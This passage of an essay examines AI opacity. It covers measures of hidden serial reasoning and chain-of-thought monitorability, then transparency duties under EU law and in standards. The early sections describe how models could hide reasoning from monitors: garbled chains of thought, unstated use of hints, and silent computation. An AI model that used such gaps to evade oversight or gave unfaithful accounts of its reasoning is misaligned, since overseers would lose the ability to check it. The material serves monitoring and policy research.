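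The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice adjusts a set of 16 numbers in repeated rounds. Each adjustment adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. This routine has no learned parameters and can't hide any reasoning worth worrying about. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better one might give less weight to paths that involve very little computation.

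These errors are small compared with the changes the measure is meant to detect. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by about 22% a year if current trends continue. A switch to reasoning in unreadable numbers could multiply that depth by a thousand at once.

### Readable but uninformative

A token can be rooted in natural language and still be uninterpretable. If training garbles a model's chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues deliberately continue to count it as rooted, because no one can predict before training how legible the text will stay. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, retells a podcast interview in which Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described reading such texts. Words like "illusions" and "vantage" turned up far more often than in normal English. Schoen estimated that they had something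 close to their usual meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. The estimate is rough and second-hand, but it describes a kind of opacity that depth doesn't measure.

One could test for this by rewording the chain of thought without changing its meaning and letting the model continue from the new version. If its answers get worse, it may have relied on something in the text that people don't see. The test isn't conclusive, since unfamiliar wording alone can make a model's answers worse. Sheffield and colleagues considered including the test in their definition but decided against it because it too requires a trained model.

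Clear text can also leave out what matters. Sheffield and colleagues warn that training a model directly on how its chain of thought looks could make the text a less faithful account of its reasoning. Such training changes the model's parameters but not its architecture, so the number of steps between one token and the next stays the same, and so does the depth under their definition. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the text might stop counting as readable, because people could no longer use it to answer questions about the reasoning. The depth would then increase by a factor as large as the number of tokens in the chain of thought. Neither result fits a case in which the text has become only somewhat less trustworthy.

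Low depth can't prevent such omissions. It forces a model to write down only calculations that are too long for one pass, and an influence on an answer may need hardly any calculation. An experiment that Dhoot reports on the forum LessWrong supports this. When 11 models received questions with hints, they often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but with hints that took some computation to use, this happened only about as often as expected by chance. Low depth therefore gives some assurance about long, complicated plans but very little about simple influences on an answer.

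The amount a model can do in one pass is also growing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In one test, researchers asked models to solve mathematics problems without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

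It is unclear how much of this increase comes from depth. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra probably also makes better use of its steps than GPT-4 does. A bound on depth limits what any model with that architecture could work out silently, but two models with the same bound can differ widely in what they do work out. Sheffield and colleagues therefore present depth as something to report alongside direct tests of this ability, not instead of them.

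Monitorability, the property AISI is interested in, is closer to the ordinary idea of transparency. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can work out what a system does, and whether it works properly, from evidence such as its actions and outputs. This definition refers to observers and what they can find out, whereas the definition of opaque serial depth involves them only in the choice of readable nodes.

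### The nine forms

Burrell's digit reader is opaque even though its depth is small. It has 400 input pixels and 25 hidden units, so computing a hidden unit takes 11 steps, computing an output takes another 6, and finding the largest of the ten outputs takes another 4. The depth is therefore at most 21, a tiny fraction of any Gemma model's, yet nobody can say what the hidden units detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't offer their measure as a general definition of opacity, and it would fail most of the checklist if used as one.

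| Form | Does opaque serial depth reflect it? |
|---|---|
| Concealment | No. COMPAS would have the same depth if Northpointe published the formula. |
| Missing skill | No. The loan formula is equally shallow for the engineer and the applicant. |
| Scale | Only if size adds steps. Parameters that work side by side add very few. |
| Foreign representation | Only in part. Hidden units count as unreadable, but the digit reader is still shallow. |
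| Training history | No. Losing the training records changes nothing. |
| Link to the world | No. The decision tree has a few steps, whatever the biology behind it. |
| Dependence on others, lost knowledge | No. The COBOL program has the same depth after its last reader retires. |
| Missing tools or resources | Only if the missing tool would make a node readable, as for DiffusionGemma. |
| Change over time | No. Retraining the loan model changes its parameters but not the number of steps. |

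Some of these failures occur because a node counts as readable or unreadable for everyone. We could instead ask which nodes a particular agent can read. Suppose a company lets its engineers see a model's chain of thought but shows users only the answer. If the model is the smallest Gemma 3 and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its depth is at most 4,490 for the engineers and about 4.5 million for the users. This change would also cover a user who sees the reasoning but can't read its language. It would not cover a bank's refusal to show someone its loan formula, because a formula with so few steps is shallow even for a person who can't read any of them.

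## What laws and standards count as transparent

A law that requires transparency contains a working definition of it, because the law has to establish who must be able to understand what. Most current transparency laws require much less than an understanding of how a model works.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's amended text of *Article 13* requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank that buys loan software. They must get comprehensible instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and how people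 can oversee it.

Humphreys never specified which elements of a process are relevant, and this list specifies them for one kind of agent. But interpreting an output is a modest aim. Suppose a bank employee reads in the manual that about four in five applicants with a risk of 0.794 fail to repay, and that the figure is less reliable for the self-employed. The employee then knows what the number means and when to doubt it, even if nobody understands the trillion-parameter network that produced it. The instructions must also describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such means could argue that there is nothing to describe.

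Article 13 partly covers opacity caused by change over time. The instructions must list any changes the developer planned when the system was first assessed, and any necessary maintenance and software updates. This prepares the bank for an update, but the employee may still not know why the same form scored 0.794 on Monday and 0.61 on Tuesday.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act gives rejected applicants no rights, but Article 86 gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, even when a bank employee makes the final decision using the system's output. The bank could name income and age as the main elements without knowing how a network combined them.

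The duties in Article 13 do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery and medical devices.

### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal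 weighting", and showed her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling a customer how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

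In the toy loan model, the bank could tell the 30-year-old who earns 30,000 euros that an income of 75,000 would have avoided the "high risk" label. At that income the score is 3 − 2.25 − 0.75 = 0, so the risk is exactly 0.5. The bank could also truthfully say that the applicant would have avoided the label at age 84, so it can choose a more or a less useful explanation.

The bank could find out what would have changed the result, even for a network with a trillion parameters, by running the network on many altered versions of the application form. The applicant would then have a usable explanation of one decision, but the network would be as hard to understand as before. The Court also requires the company to describe the principles it applied, and for some networks perhaps nobody can state them. National courts will have to decide whether to read this requirement strictly, which would bar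 lenders from using such networks for fully automated decisions, or more loosely, so that a few sentences about what would have changed the result are enough.

The words "actually applied" rule out the false manual that made loan software transparent under Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition. But a false explanation is harder to detect than to prohibit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to get the formula, her own values and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a right to all of this. She is entitled to a true explanation, but she may need a court or regulator to find out whether the one she receives is true.

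A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the customer's right of access. This procedure is close to Burrell's proposal for a confidential auditor. Under it, the judges in Loomis's case, who never saw the formula, would have received it.

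### When disclosure is not enough to prove a defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, but only for certain kinds of damage, such as injuries and damaged property. It does not cover loan refusals. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date, one day earlier than the original.

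An injured person normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under the directive, a court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. According to DataGuidance, claimants do not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

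The directive treats secrecy separately from complexity. If a manufacturer ignores a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The presumption for complexity applies when claimants still face excessive difficulties despite the disclosure of evidence. The directive therefore distinguishes a hidden three-parameter formula from a published network that nobody can follow, and several of the formal definitions do not. Courts can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which helps when a company buries one important fact in two million pages.

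*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines the difficulties an expert would face in cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. It concludes that proving a defect or fault and linking it to the damage could be very hard, even if the defendant cooperates and hands over the documentation, training data and logs. One reason is that these systems learn correlations rather than causes. Another is that some continue to learn in use, so the system an expert examines may differ from the one that caused the accident.

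The presumption makes the manufacturer bear more of the cost when nobody can establish what went wrong, but it does not help anyone understand the product. It is hard to predict when it will apply, because national courts decide in each case whether the difficulties are excessive.

### Levels for each audience and points for disclosure

IEEE, an international association of engineers, published standard 7001 for autonomous systems, such as robots, in 2021. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard has five levels of transparency for each group of stakeholders, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The groups are users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot could reach level 4 for its users but only level 1 for accident investigators, so whether a system counts as transparent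 under the standard depends on the group.

In a draft of the standard, level 1 gives users a description of how the system works, and level 2 gives them interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs. These requirements are easy to test because a tester can check whether each function exists.

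The levels do not measure how well anyone understands the system's inner workings. Loan software could answer "What if I earned 75,000 euros?" by rerunning the model with that income, whatever the model's size. "Why did you refuse me?" is harder to answer. A program attached to a network could produce plausible but false reasons, and a tester who checks only that the software answers would not notice that they were false.

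The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop large, general-purpose AI models. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. Two researchers independently scored 13 companies on every indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores, which suggests disclosure is fairly easy to measure.

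The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall may be partly due to changes in the index, which had 55 new indicators and covered a different set of companies. But companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, even though they publish model parameters.

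IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its Granite 3 8B model. It named its data sources, released code for training and running the model, and estimated that the model cost $10 million. But the model has roughly eight billion parameters, far more than anyone could read. None of the index's 100 indicators measures whether anyone can explain why a model gives a particular output, so a company could score 100 with a model that nobody understands.

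A company can even earn a point without having the relevant information. If its cloud provider holds the figures on energy use, for example, Wan and colleagues generally give the point if the company says so and names the provider. This is fair to the company, but readers still don't learn how much energy the training used.

*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that sharing every document and all the code does not amount to transparency if the relevant audience cannot understand them. By that standard, the index measures disclosure rather than transparency. It is still useful because much remains undisclosed. For 27 of the indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary.

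### Which forms these rules reach

| Form | How far the laws and standards go |
|---|---|
| Concealment | All of them address it, but a court may see a trade secret that the customer does not. |
| Missing skill | Article 13 requires comprehensible instructions for deployers, and the GDPR an intelligible explanation for customers. IEEE 7001 has separate levels for users. The index does not test understanding. |
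| Scale | The Product Liability Directive eases proof. A company could meet the other standards, except perhaps the GDPR on a strict reading, with a model too large for anyone to understand. |
| Foreign representation | The same applies. None of them specifically requires anyone to know what a hidden unit detects. |
| Training history | The index covers it in most detail. Article 13 requires information about training data only "when appropriate". |
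| Link to the world | Article 13 requires tested accuracy, but no account of causes or mechanisms. |
| Dependence on others, lost knowledge | Written instructions can outlast the staff who wrote them. The index may give a point for naming whoever has the information. |
| Missing tools or resources | The directive can help a claimant for whom technical analysis is excessively difficult. |
| Change over time | Article 13 covers planned changes, and the index asks for a change log. Neither requires an explanation of why one person's score changed. |

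The GDPR may address the last form more fully than the table suggests. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could ask why her actual assessment differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had shown her. A loan applicant might use the same reasoning to ask why Tuesday's score differs from Monday's, though the case did not concern an update.

### Is any system wholly inscrutable?

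In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that policymakers should not accept the claim that nobody can understand a system, which companies sometimes make when asked to explain theirs. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is fit for that purpose before they use it, so they can explain its goals and design, and what they know about its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that calling systems inscrutable distracts from the power of the people who choose to use them.

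Kroll is right that a lender can always answer some important questions, such as why it bought a network, how it tested the network and what error rate it accepted. If it has no answers, that is a good reason not to let it use the network. But the engineer who built Burrell's digit reader could answer all these questions and still not know what the hidden units detect. Calling a system "not wholly inscrutable" is therefore a weak claim, since a rejected applicant may be asking about the part that nobody understands.

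Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem*, start from the decisions a system produces. They worry that organisations cite trade secrets, or the risk that people will game the system, to hide decisions that serve their own interests at society's expense. They propose that strong disparities between social groups, or a lopsided pattern of errors, should create a presumption, which the organisation could rebut, in favour of further disclosure.

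Suppose a lender refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, but accepts only 20 of every 1,000 who would not. It limits its losses by wrongly refusing many reliable applicants. Under the proposal, this imbalance could be enough to make the lender either justify its secrecy or disclose more. A considerable advantage is that people can notice the pattern without understanding the model. However, the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a regulator would need to estimate how many would have, for instance from a trial in which the lender accepts a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

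Cofone and Strandburg argue that useful disclosures, such as the characteristics of the training data, are possible even for technically inscrutable algorithms. This is plausible, but some opacity can remain even after full disclosure. Where Suzuki and Wang's limit applies, a company could release its data, code and parameters, answer every question truthfully, and still be unable to give an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

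That limit does not excuse the company. Kroll's point that somebody chose to use the system is a good argument for the Product Liability Directive's approach. Even if neither side can explain an accident after full disclosure, the manufacturer decided to sell the product, while the injured person may have had no say in it.
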